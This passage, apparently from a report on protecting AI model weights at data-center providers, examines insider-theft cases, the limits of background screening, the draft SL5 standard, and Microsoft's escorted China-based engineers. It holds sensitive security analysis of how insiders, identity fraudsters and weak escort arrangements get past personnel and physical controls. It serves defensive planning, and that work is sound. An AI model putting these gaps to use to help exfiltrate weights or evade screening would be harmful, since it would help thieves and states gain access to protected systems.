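| Abouammo, Twitter | Media manager with a user lookup tool | Looked up Saudi critics for pay | Unclear; FBI interview in 2018 | About three months | Convicted, 42 months, later resentencing ordered |
| Alzabarah, Twitter | Site reliability engineer with access to user data | Allegedly viewed over 6,000 users' data | Warning to Twitter | Six months | Left the U.S., charged in 2019 |
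| TaskUs agents, Coinbase | Outsourced support agents who could view accounts | Sold customers' details | Disputed | Weeks to months, disputed | Dismissals, one reported arrest of a former agent |
| Roque, C&M Software | Junior developer or IT operator with a company login | Sold his login and enabled remote access | Call from another bank | Over three months from first payment to theft | Arrested, confessed |
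| Ramesh, Cisco | Former employee who could still reach the cloud account | Deleted 456 virtual machines | Service outage | One day, with up to two weeks of disruption | Guilty plea, two years in prison |
| Sharp, Ubiquiti | Senior developer with cloud administration rights | Stole data and demanded a ransom | Exposed home internet address | About three months until the FBI search | Guilty plea, six years in prison |
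| Akhter brothers, Opexus | Newly fired staff at a government contractor | Allegedly deleted about 96 databases | Missing databases | About an hour | Charged in 2025 |
| Guard, Iceland | Security guard at a data center | Suspected of helping burglars | Missing computers | Two months of burglaries | Arrested in 2018 |

These people had widely different motives. Barksdale and Ruiz acted for private reasons, Roque and the TaskUs agents took money from criminals, and Abouammo took money from an aide to a prince. The Akhter brothers had just lost their jobs. A provider that screens staff only for debt or foreign ties would miss several of these people.

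Their methods are more alike. Most used access that came with the job or that the company had failed to revoke. Ruiz also cracked passwords, but none of the others is known to have needed a newly discovered software flaw or the kind of firmware attack that researchers demonstrate at conferences. Two of the most damaging thefts involved workers in ordinary jobs, and Abouammo was not an engineer.

The companies noticed damage much faster than they noticed copying. Cisco's customers lost their service at once, and BMP learned of the missing money within two hours. Ruiz looked through accounts for about three years, and Alzabarah for six months. The companies often found out from outside, through a worried parent, another bank or a warning. A lab can't count on an outsider to tell it that someone has copied its weights.

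### Why the cases give no rate

These cases can't tell a lab how likely a given technician is to steal from it. A rate needs the number of abuses and the number of people who had the opportunity. Providers rarely publish how many people hold privileged access, and public cases include only the abuses that someone both detected and disclosed. Roughly:

public cases = actual abuses × share detected × share of those disclosed

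If companies detect 90% of abuses and disclose half of those, ten public cases would mean about 22 actual abuses. If they detect 20% and disclose a quarter of those, the same ten cases would mean 200. These percentages are hypothetical, and no one has the data to say which set is closer to the truth.

The known cases may make insiders look clumsier than they are. Deleted machines and missing money are easy to notice, but a careful person who copies one file may never appear in any record. State agents are probably underrepresented too, since they have more help hiding what they do.

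Disclosure is just as selective. Google confirmed an earlier dismissal of the same kind only after Barksdale's was in the news. The New York Times reported Alzabarah's case in October 2018, nearly three years after Twitter confronted him. TaskUs reportedly fired the 226 workers in January 2025, but Coinbase didn't tell its customers until May, the same week as the ransom demand. Breach-notification laws generally cover personal data, so they wouldn't require a lab to announce that its model weights had been stolen, although other rules might.

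Even a well-known case can be hard to count. In the TaskUs theft, the company says two employees were involved, while the plaintiffs say there may have been many more. Anyone compiling statistics could record the case as one incident, two offenders or a much larger conspiracy.

Famous cases can also make abuse seem more common than it is, because they are easy to remember. They come from companies that together employed hundreds of thousands of people over 15 years, most of whom presumably never misused their access. A provider could produce better evidence by hiring testers to offer staff fake bribes or by auditing a random sample of logins, then publishing the failures and the number of people tested.

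## Background checks and what they can detect

Some of the people in the previous section would probably have passed any check an employer could lawfully run. No public account suggests that Barksdale, Alzabarah or Roque had a criminal record when they were hired. The Akhter brothers did have records, and Opexus might have found them with a search that went back far enough. The brothers pleaded guilty to their earlier crimes in 2015, and a seven-year search, a common length, would miss those pleas for anyone hired after 2022.

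Screening checks what applicants claim about themselves against records and other people's accounts. It works best against someone who already has something to hide when hired. Most studies of insiders suggest that such people are a minority.

### What each check tests

| Check | What it tests | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Whether the documents are genuine and belong to the applicant | A real identity that the applicant has stolen or borrowed |
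| Right to work | Whether the named person may legally take the job | The same fraud |
| Criminal record | Recorded convictions, sometimes pending charges | Crimes abroad, crimes nobody detected, old convictions outside the search |
| Employment history | Whether the applicant held the jobs listed, and any gaps | Misconduct that a former employer won't mention |
| Credit | Debts, bankruptcies and court judgments | Private debts, relatives' debts, later money trouble |
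| Foreign ties | Relatives, contacts, travel and business interests that a state could exploit | Ties that the applicant hides |
| Interviews | Whether the applicant's story holds together and what others think of them | Practiced liars, and references who are friends |
| Rescreening | New convictions, debts and contacts since the last check | Anything that leaves no record |

A second problem, not shown in the table, is that honest people also have debts, relatives abroad and old arrests. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before, according to an excerpt that a reader posted under Schneier's blog entry *Insider Threats* (2005). The arrests were for offences ranging from violence to alcohol and drugs. The same reader objected that arrests prove little and asked how many of the offenders had been convicted. Even if every arrest had led to a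 conviction, a criminal-record check would have missed the other 70%.

Credit checks rest on the plausible idea that people in debt are easier to bribe. However, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study of 209 offenders for the U.S. Defense Department, found that money was a motive for only 28% of those who began spying after 1989, down from 45% in the 1980s. In the later group, 68% received no payment.

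### Applicants who use someone else's identity

Every other check depends on the identity check. If an applicant uses the identity of a real American with a clean history, the criminal, credit and right-to-work searches all return accurate information about that American, not the applicant.

North Korea has used stolen identities on a large scale to place IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies, mainly to earn wages for the state. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check, using a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 noticed when the new employee's laptop started loading malware.

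In June 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states. A laptop farm is a home or office where an accomplice keeps company laptops running, so that a worker abroad seems to be logging in from the United States. Prosecutors alleged that one group had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. They also alleged that one worker took export-controlled data from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A month later a judge sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. Her operation had helped workers get jobs at 309 companies. In November the department announced five more guilty pleas, in schemes that affected more than 136 companies.

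Amazon's experience is more relevant here because Amazon is a cloud provider. Its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024. According to Bloomberg, at least one impostor still got in through a contractor and worked as a system administrator. Amazon became suspicious because the person's keystrokes took slightly too long to arrive.

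Different departments may each hold part of the evidence. For example, human resources knows that a new hire wanted the laptop sent to an unexpected address, while the security team knows where the logins come from. SpyCloud's *2025 Insider Threat Pulse Report* (2025), a vendor's survey of 100 security leaders, lists manual coordination between the two departments as a weakness. For provider staff, an outside agency that ran the checks and kept the results may also hold part of the evidence.

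This fraud works much better for remote engineers and support agents than for technicians, who have to turn up at the building. A provider can make it harder by having someone meet each new hire, compare their face with their identity document and hand over the laptop in person, but this won't stop everyone. The Washington Times (2008) reported that nine of 11 Americans who had begun spying since 2000 held security clearances, and that three of those nine had hidden parts of their past or used false identities or documents to get them. Herbig told the newspaper that 11 cases were too few to establish a trend, but they show that applicants can deceive government investigators too.

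### Which standards reach the data hall

No general law specifies how a provider must screen the people who work on a lab's commercial cluster. Several standards apply if the provider also serves a government or if a customer writes them into a contract.

| Standard | What it requires | Subcontractors and short-term staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST SP 800-53, controls PS-3 and PS-7 | Screening before access, with checks and rescreening dates that the organization chooses | PS-7 extends the organization's rules to outside firms |
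| FedRAMP | The same controls for cloud services that U.S. agencies use | Covered through PS-7 |
| U.S. defense cloud rules | Stricter investigations, and citizenship or residence rules at higher levels | Covered if they have access to the system or its data |
| FBI rules for criminal-justice data | State and national fingerprint checks | Names contractors and cleaners, but exempts people under constant escort |
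| BS 7858 (UK) | Identity, five-year history, financial and criminal-record checks | Covered if a contract adopts the standard |
| UK government vetting | A baseline check, then deeper vetting for sensitive posts | Covers contractors on government work |

PS-3, the control for an organization's own people, requires screening before access and rescreening under conditions the organization sets, so two companies can both comply while running very different checks. *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, a copy of NIST's text, includes an optional addition that covers citizenship.

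PS-7 matters more for provider staff. It requires an organization to set personnel rules for outside firms, make the firms follow them and monitor compliance. The firms must also report when someone with a badge or system access leaves or changes jobs. A lab that adopted PS-7 would therefore learn of an agency technician's departure if the agency told the provider and the provider told the lab. A separate NIST control, SR-3(3), requires the main contractor to include the same terms in its subcontracts, but it concerns supply-chain controls and applies only if an organization chooses it.

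FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for U.S. federal agencies, specifies some of the details that NIST leaves open, including how often staff must be rescreened. It requires a reinvestigation every five years for the most sensitive civilian positions, but none for low-risk positions or most moderate-risk ones. A technician in a low-risk position could therefore work for ten years after a single check.

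Defense cloud rules sort systems into Impact Levels. The online control reference *PS-3(3) Personnel Screening* (myctrl.tools) lists an extra screening control for Levels 4 to 6, with criteria that depend on the information in the system. In practice, people who run Level 4 and 5 systems generally have to be "U.S. persons", mostly citizens and permanent residents. Level 6 systems hold secret information, and the people who run them must be citizens with a clearance. Large cloud companies run these systems in separate regions with separately screened staff, so a lab that rents ordinary commercial machines from the same company gets none of that protection.

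The FBI's rules are the clearest about who needs screening. Anyone with unescorted access to unencrypted criminal-justice data, or to the secure area that holds it, needs a fingerprint check, including engineers and cleaners. Fingerprints also link a record to a person rather than just a name, which makes a borrowed name much less useful. But the check finds only people whose prints are already on file, so a North Korean engineer who has never been to the United States would pass.

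BS 7858 began as a British standard for screening security guards and now covers other people who work in secure environments. It lets someone start work after preliminary checks while the employer completes the rest, normally within 12 weeks. A technician on a three-month contract, like those at Google around 2021, could have about a week left when the employer finishes the checks.

British government vetting starts with a baseline check of identity, right to work, recent employment and unspent convictions (those recent or serious enough that the law still requires disclosure). Higher levels add checks of finances and the Security Service's records and, for the most sensitive posts, a long interview. Companies must also provide aftercare for vetted staff. The UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021) describes this as "more than the completion of annual forms", covering welfare,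 discipline and monitoring. An agency that employs someone for three months has little reason to provide this aftercare.

The US government decides whether to let someone into its buildings and computer systems separately from whether to trust them with national security, according to *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a federal summary. Someone with a badge therefore may not have been investigated as deeply as someone with a clearance. RAND adds that agencies evaluate the character and conduct of contractors as well as employees.

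*People risks for owners* (2023), from the British protective security agency NPSA, advises private data centers to screen contractors in the same way as employees, and to assess the risk and find alternatives where that is impossible. It warns that tight recruitment schedules create pressure to skip checks, especially for short jobs. It also describes the problem of companies renewing a contractor's contract for years with little or no rescreening. NPSA advises customers to ask the operator for assurance that it screens staff. All of this is guidance, so providers can ignore it.

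### The private clearance in the SL5 draft

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal for AI labs in their March 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is designed to meet RAND's highest Security Level, which is for labs that face the most capable states. Under the draft, a lab would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. It would review these levels once a year and whenever a job changes.

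Everyone on the scale fills in a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the long questionnaire for U.S. security clearance applicants, covering past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and crimes. The private version uses only sources that a company may lawfully consult. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, interviewers also talk to the applicant and references.

Rescreening happens every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring raises a concern or the person moves to a more sensitive job. This is far more often than FedRAMP requires. On this schedule, a technician who leaves after three months would still never be rescreened, and one who stays for two years would be rescreened once.

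Duties also increase with the level. From SenL-3 people report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, from SenL-4 they give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 some restrictions continue after they leave. The draft extends sensitivity levels to outside developers and calls for main contractors to include its security terms in contracts with relevant subcontractors. It also calls for due diligence on companies further up the supply chain, such as a supplier's own suppliers. A repair technician below SenL-5 would need an escort in the most secure areas, so the draft doesn't depend on clearing every visitor.

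Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list it first among their open questions. They think labs may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. The SL5 Task Force's later *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, apparently from June 2026, sets out two paths. One uses government investigators and gives the strongest assurance, while the other uses the five private levels.

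Their doubt seems justified. A private company can ask the same questions as the SF-86, but an applicant who lies to it may lose only the job, whereas lying on the government form is a federal crime. Government investigators can also compare the answers with intelligence files. These differences weaken the foreign-ties check most, because a private screener has little evidence of such ties beyond what the applicant admits.

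### What the law allows and what waiting costs

In the United States, an employer that buys a background report needs the applicant's written permission and must let the applicant dispute the report before rejecting them because of it. For jobs that pay less than $75,000, federal law generally bars the report from including arrests more than seven years old that didn't lead to a conviction. Around ten states restrict credit checks. Most private employers can't use lie detectors or ask about an applicant's mental health before making an offer. The federal security clearance form, the SF-86, does ask about mental health.

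A private employer generally can't restrict hiring to citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it, so a lab can't simply apply the defense department's rule to its commercial cluster. In the European Union, companies need a basis in law to process criminal records. A British employer that orders a basic check sees only unspent convictions.

These limits protect people from losing work over old mistakes or their families' origins. There is also a security case for them, because a provider that turned away everyone with relatives in China would lose many honest engineers and give others a reason to hide their family ties.

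Screening can also make posts harder to fill, which about half of the operators in the 2026 Uptime survey already found difficult. Suppose a site has 25 technician posts, each contract lasts three months and screening takes four weeks. If each contract is followed by a new hire and the post stays empty during the check, the site loses 400 of its 1,300 weeks of work a year, or nearly a third. With one-year contracts, it would lose 100. A provider can start the checks earlier, but good candidates may take another job while they wait. Longer contracts are probably the cheapest way to limit the staffing gaps that better screening would cause.

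### People who change after they are hired

The best-known British evidence comes from a 2013 study by CPNI (now NPSA). CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* describes the study as a review of insider cases from the UK and overseas. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, reports that only 6% of the cases were deliberate infiltrations. The study attributed 88% of the acts to permanent staff, 7% to contractors and 5% to agency or temporary workers. Those shares don't show that contractors are safer, since nobody knows how many workers of each type had access.

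The 6% may also be too low for an AI lab. It counts only detected cases, and a trained infiltrator is harder to detect than an angry employee. Screening had presumably already turned some infiltrators away. And few of the organizations in a 2013 study would have held anything a state wanted as much as it might want a frontier model's weights. Still, the figure would have to be at least eight times higher for infiltrators to make up half of all insiders.

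American studies of spies mostly record who made the first approach. Of the 67 offenders in Herbig's most recent group, 60% volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. In an older count in *Treason 101*, a U.S. government training series, a foreign service made the first approach in 29 of 140 cases, or about a fifth. According to Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, in the same series, about 75% of the Americans with security clearances arrested for espionage over 20 years had either volunteered or been recruited by a friend who had volunteered.

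A volunteer could have planned the crime before applying for the job, so these figures are weaker evidence than the British one of when the intent formed. They do suggest that a provider shouldn't look only for people whom a foreign service has already recruited. Herbig also found growing shares of contractors and of people without clearances, whom the government may never have vetted.

A background check can't find problems that begin after it is done, as David Smith's case shows. Smith became a security guard at the British embassy in Berlin in 2016 and later spied for Russia. Money seems to have been only a secondary motive. Around 2018 his wife moved back to Ukraine, and he reported depression and drank heavily, according to NPSA's *If you have people, you have an Insider Risk*.

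Sometimes warning signs exist but nobody puts them together. Aaron Alexis, a Navy contractor with a secret clearance, used a valid badge to enter the Washington Navy Yard in 2013 and killed 12 people. INSA (2020), an association of American intelligence officials and contractors, cites a Defense Department review that found missed warnings from his 2007 background investigation up to the weeks before the attack. In another paper, INSA (2020) argues that insider threats are "not just hired; they are grown", and that checks at hiring or at long intervals are not enough.

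The warning signs in NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), a poster that draws on the 2013 study, include personal problems, declining performance at work and uncertain employment. Nearly every agency technician has uncertain employment, so that sign can't help identify which of them are a risk. But a provider can respond to it by offering steadier contracts, or at least by treating people decently when it ends their contracts.

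The evidence for much of this is thin. Paul Martin, who once ran the British agency, told an audience at CREST, a British center for research on security threats, that the field relies more on custom than on data. CREST's *Ten top tips on insider risk*, which summarizes his book, says that no single process, including pre-employment screening, is an adequate defense. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how much screening helps.

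### The arithmetic of rare insiders

A rough calculation helps with that question. Let *p* be the share of people with access who are malicious, and *N* the number of people with access. If each person's intentions are independent of the others', then:

chance of at least one malicious person = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 7% for a colocation site where 75 people can reach the racks and about 92% for a cloud company where 2,500 people have physical or administrative access. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the cloud company's chance falls to about 22%. The result depends heavily on *p*, which is unknown.

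Turnover also raises the chance. It is about 2.5% if 25 technicians stay all year and about 9.5% if 100 people fill the same 25 posts over the year, though each of the 100 has less time to do harm.

Suppose a provider screens 2,000 people, two of whom are malicious, with a check that catches half of the malicious people and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would flag one malicious person and about 40 others, so each flagged person would have roughly a 1 in 41 chance of being malicious. Dismissing everyone flagged would be unjust, and the provider would lose about 40 good workers. Interviewing them all would be reasonable and might take a few weeks, but it would miss the second malicious person, whom the check didn't flag.

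Assuming that checks catch half is also generous. If only about 6% of insiders join with bad intent, a check at hiring can detect the rest only through signs such as debt or an earlier crime, and many of them show none. *Organizational science and cybersecurity*, a research review, notes that malicious insiders are so rare that studying them takes a long time. A provider that tested its screening on its own staff might wait decades to learn whether it worked.

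A real mass check flagged far fewer people. In January 2024, British police forces finished checking the names of more than 307,000 officers, staff and volunteers against a national police database, after a serving officer murdered Sarah Everard. Of these, 461 people (about 0.15%) were referred for further action or review. Nine of those cases led to criminal investigations, and the forces took no further action in 97 others. A records search can therefore be quite precise, but it finds only people someone has already reported.

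Screening helps less than reducing the number of people with access. In the example with 2,500 people, a check that removes half of the malicious applicants lowers the chance of having at least one from 92% to a little over 70%. Cutting the group to 75 people lowers it to 7% without any screening. A provider could do both and save the most expensive checks for the few people who can work alone.

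## Escorting technicians and remote engineers

A technician or engineer who isn't cleared to work alone can still do a repair with an escort. In a data hall, the escort stands beside the technician. For remote work, the escort may watch a shared screen or enter changes that an engineer elsewhere has written. The provider trusts the escort, but the technician or engineer is the one who knows how to do the repair, so escorting fails as a safeguard when the escort can't follow the work.

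### What an escort has to do

Before the work starts, the escort checks that the machine and the visitor's tools and parts match the ticket. The escort then watches the work, stops it if it departs from the ticket, and records what happened.

A useful escort understands the work, sees all of it, has the authority to halt it and isn't watching too many people. Suppose the ticket is for a new network card and the visitor removes a drive. An escort won't object if they can't tell a drive from a card, are standing at the front of the rack while the visitor works at the back, or have a manager who has made it clear that repairs must not run late. An escort with three visitors in different aisles may not see it happen.

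A dishonest visitor can succeed if any one of these conditions fails. The record is still of some use then, because it gives investigators a name and a time, and the prospect of an investigation may deter some people. But an escort who didn't understand the work can only record the visitor's description of it.

### The rules in NIST's catalog and the SL5 draft

FedRAMP's *Maintenance* gives the current text of MA-5, the control for maintenance workers in NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. An organization must keep a list of authorized maintenance workers or companies and check that anyone working without an escort has the required authorization. It must also name staff with the authorization and technical competence to supervise workers who lack the required authorization.

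A stricter addition, MA-5(1), covers workers who lack the right clearance or aren't U.S. citizens. Their escorts must be fully cleared and "technically qualified". Before the work starts, someone must wipe any memory that loses its contents without power, and remove or disconnect any storage that retains data. If that is impossible, the organization must apply its own alternative safeguard.

The storage step may protect more than the escort does, because a visitor can't copy data that is no longer in the machine. On an AI server, switching off the power clears the accelerators' memory, and staff can lock the drives away during the repair. Firmware chips usually stay on the board, so the provider would need another safeguard for them, such as comparing the firmware before and after the repair. FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its sets of controls for cloud services, requires only the escort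 part of MA-5(1), so a provider can meet it and still let an escorted visitor work on a machine that holds data.

According to grokify's *MA*, a copy of NIST's maintenance controls, useful entries in a maintenance record include the date and time, the work done, the names of the workers and the escort, and the parts removed or replaced.

PE-2(3) governs who may enter the building without an escort. The organization can limit unescorted access to people with clearances for all the information in the system, people with formal authorization, or people who need access to all that information. It can also write its own rule, so two providers can both comply while letting very different people in unescorted.

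The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies PE-2(3) to "Red Zones", the hardened areas that hold every machine with network access to protected models. Only people at SenL-5, the highest of the draft's private clearance levels, may enter without an escort. A SenL-5 holder must continuously escort everyone else, including vendors and people at SenL-4, and the site must log everything the escorted people do.

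SenL-5 measures trust, and a trusted custodian of model weights may know little about power supplies or GPU boards. The draft's escort rule doesn't also require technical skill. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete standard on existing government baselines, which may include such a requirement. Stating it outright would be better, as Microsoft's experience with the U.S. Defense Department suggests.

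### How Microsoft came to use digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover the department's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. The citizenship rules for those levels were a problem for Microsoft because many of its engineers worked in India, China and the European Union.

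Indy Crowley, then a senior program manager at Microsoft, told ProPublica that defense officials had raised the possibility of hiring U.S. citizens to maintain the cloud. He said the extra labor costs would have made moving to the cloud too expensive for the government, and described escorts as "the path of least resistance". He had also argued to federal officials that they couldn't be sure only citizens had written the software they bought from other vendors. His point about software is fair, but a customer can test software before installing it, whereas a command typed into a live system takes effect at once.

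A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had opposed the plan as too risky and that Crowley and another manager had dismissed the concerns. Crowley said he didn't recall the discussion. Microsoft began hiring escorts around 2016, first through contacts at the defense company Lockheed Martin and later through staffing firms.

An engineer in China opened a ticket, and a cleared escort in the United States picked it up and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and sent the commands. The escort then pasted them into the federal system.

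One staffing firm, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. It advertised the job at $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica. The job mainly required a secret-level clearance, and the advertisement listed technical skills as "nice to have". Many of the escorts had come from the military, some with little coding experience.

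One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." The escort said that training didn't close the skills gap and that the work varied too much to learn on the job. Insight Global replied that it evaluates candidates' technical abilities in interviews and trains the people it hires.

Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the escort system, agreed that escorts would not know if a script with an innocent name did something malicious. He thought they had a narrower purpose, which was to keep engineers from viewing passwords and customer data and to provide "a recording and a witness". He also thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

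### What Microsoft told the government

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025 to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access" stated that screened operators would escort anyone who had not been screened.

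Microsoft didn't mention in the plan that the unscreened people included foreign citizens working abroad, that it had operations in China, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing firm. An official reading those paragraphs could easily have pictured one American employee helping another whose background check wasn't finished. Under FedRAMP's current guidance for MA-5, providers should document any nationality requirements for maintenance workers, or the lack of them, which would have exposed the gap.

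DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. But when ProPublica first asked about digital escorts, a DISA spokesperson contacted more than three dozen people at the agency and found no one who knew of the escorts. A former Insight Global contractor had complained to the Defense Department in 2024. DISA's inspector general passed the complaint to agency management and closed the case.

Microsoft hired and paid an outside assessor, Kratos, to check its compliance, as the government's process allows. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos denied that payment influenced its assessments. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, thought officials had failed to ask "the perfect question", though he also wanted Microsoft to admit it was wrong. An AI lab that reads its provider's security documents could make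 the same mistake, so it should ask where the escorted engineers work, who employs the escorts and what the escorts know about the systems.

The practice extended beyond the Pentagon. ProPublica found that engineers in China had also worked on Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments used. Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar escort arrangement there. This cloud holds less sensitive information, but the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it for criminal and civil investigations.

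Amazon and Oracle told ProPublica that they didn't use staff in China to support federal customers, and Google said its public-sector business had no digital escort program. These answers don't cover commercial customers, so a lab can't learn from them who supports the machines it rents.

Microsoft's main defense was that its engineers abroad had no direct access to customer systems or data. It said it trained the escorts, ran automated code reviews and had an employee in the United States review requests for causes for concern through an internal process called Lockbox. A former vice president, Pradeep Nair, added that audit logs could reveal problems and called the remaining risk minimal. These layers might catch an attack that an escort missed, but it is hard to judge how often because Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox works.

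### What the Pentagon changed and what it found

Three days after the first story, Microsoft announced that engineering teams in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud, ProPublica reported. The company later suggested that it would do the same for civilian agencies. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust", an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful into the code, ProPublica reported. The letter was a warning, less serious than a notice that can lead to a contract's termination.

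In September, according to ProPublica, new rules allowed only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they were giving access to. Providers also had to log the identities of the escort and the escorted person, the country of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. NIST's guidelines had long included the requirement for qualified escorts in on-site maintenance.

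The September rules still allowed escorted engineers from other foreign countries, although Hegseth had written in July that no foreign engineer should ever maintain the department's systems. In December Congress put a ban into law. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes it as covering anyone based in China or another adversarial country. *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (GovWin, 2025) describes a ban on those countries' citizens, even when an American supervises them. The two descriptions differ on whether the ban covers a Chinese citizen working in Seattle or an American working in Shanghai.

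DISA went further in a guide dated June 30, 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's summary, says that providers may escort people who need to enter a building but have no electronic access, such as cleaners and maintenance workers. Anyone who can log in, run commands, view protected information or provide technical support must meet the personnel requirements themselves. If that reading is right, the Pentagon no longer accepts an escort as a substitute for screening a remote engineer, though providers may get time to close existing gaps. None of these rules apply to a commercial AI cluster unless its customer writes similar terms into the contract.

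No investigator has publicly reported that an escorted engineer stole data or planted code. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that the Pentagon couldn't comment on whether its investigation had found anything. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, wondered whether the arrangement could partly explain the country's cybersecurity troubles over the years, but offered no evidence. He had served on the federal board that investigated the 2023 theft of about 60,000 State Department emails. The board's report didn't mention digital escorts, and neither Coker nor Sherman, another member, recalled discussing them.

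The public record shows a serious exposure but no proven harm. The lack of proven harm isn't strong evidence of safety, because at least one escort said they couldn't have recognized an attack.

### Why more escorts wouldn't have helped

The arrangement failed most clearly on understanding. An escort with a clearance and a short training course was supervising specialists in many different products.

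The escorts could see much more than someone looking over an engineer's shoulder because they handled every command. But a short command can start a long program whose contents never appear on the screen. For example, an engineer couldn't have read terabytes of model weights over a video call, but a single change that looked approved might have allowed someone else to copy them.

Erickson said that an escort who suspected malicious activity would end the session and file a report. That safeguard is less useful if the escort can't tell what is suspicious. The escort who spoke to ProPublica had warned Microsoft over several years that escorts lacked expertise. Microsoft repeatedly thanked the escort, but ProPublica couldn't establish whether the company acted on the warnings.

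Workload doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Even 900 exchanges a month with engineers in China would be 18 for each of the 50 escorts, or less than one per working day. The escorts also handled work for engineers elsewhere, which could raise the figure considerably, but a larger team with the same skills would still have pasted in the same commands. Microsoft needed a smaller team that knew the systems well, even at several times the pay.

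### An escorted accelerator repair

Suppose an equipment maker sends a field engineer to replace the board that connects eight GPUs in a server. The provider has moved the lab's work elsewhere and shut down the server, and one of its technicians escorts the engineer.

The escorting technician doesn't need to know how to diagnose the fault, but does need to know which parts the job involves, so that they will object if the engineer reaches for anything else, such as a drive or a service port. Much of this work is easier to follow than digital work, because a board is large and the escort can see whether it has been installed. Supervision is harder when the engineer plugs in a laptop to run diagnostic software. The escort then sees only a progress bar and has to trust the software, much as Microsoft's escorts had to trust a script. The provider can avoid this by running approved diagnostic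 software from its own laptop.

Racks have a front and a back, so the escort should stand on the same side as the engineer. An engineer leaning into an open case hides most of it, so the engineer should lay out removed parts where both can count them. If two engineers come and one goes to fetch a tool, a single escort has to stop the work or leave one of them alone. A camera over the work area helps with the record, but someone watching from another room can't physically intervene.

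The maker's contract should let the escorting technician pause the job without having to prove that anything is wrong, because a junior employee may hesitate to interrupt a senior specialist while an expensive server sits idle. The provider should accept some false alarms. Each escort should probably watch only one open machine at a time, though the same escort could watch several painters in an empty corridor.

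This repair meets the four conditions fairly well, provided the escort is a technician rather than a guard. The lab still depends on the provider, which employs the escort. An escort may be bribed too, and a provider acting under government orders can tell the escort to look away. In colocation, the lab can send its own engineer as the escort. A lab that rents whole servers could try to negotiate the same right for the most sensitive repairs.

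### How many escorts a site needs

A very large site might have 50 escorted visits a day, made up of some of the 10 to 30 hardware repairs estimated earlier for 100,000 GPUs, repeat visits, and work on power, cooling and cleaning. If each visit takes 45 minutes, the escorts spend 37.5 hours a day with visitors:

50 visits × 0.75 hours = 37.5 hours

| Assumption | Escort hours a day |
| --- | --- |
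| 50 visits of 45 minutes | 37.5 |
| The same, plus 15 minutes each for meeting the visitor and completing the record | 50 |
| Two escorts for every 45-minute visit | 75 |

The last row is one possible reading of the SL5 draft, which also requires two authorized people in a Red Zone at all times. If the visitor doesn't count as one of them, every visit takes two escorts.

An escort on an eight-hour shift might spend six hours with visitors. On the lowest estimate, the site would need about seven shifts a day, or 49 a week. Covering those shifts would take ten people working five days a week, or perhaps 12 to allow for holidays, illness and training. Twelve people would be about 2% of the nearly 550 workers at Microsoft's Fairwater site.

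Visits also bunch together. If all 50 fall within a ten-hour day, between three and four are under way at once, on average. If they start at random times, more than six are under way about 9% of the time, and a site with six escorts on duty would have to keep some visitors waiting.

Finding skilled escorts will probably be harder than paying them. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 37.5 escort hours a day would cost about $1.4 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a cluster of that size. But the people best able to escort a GPU repair are those who could do it themselves, and they are already hard to hire.

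A site that is short of escorts might assign several visitors to each one, send a guard instead, or let a familiar contractor go in alone. These measures keep repairs on schedule, but each gives up one of the conditions that make escorting work. Familiarity is an especially poor reason to skip the escort, because a contractor who has visited every week for a year also knows when nobody is watching.

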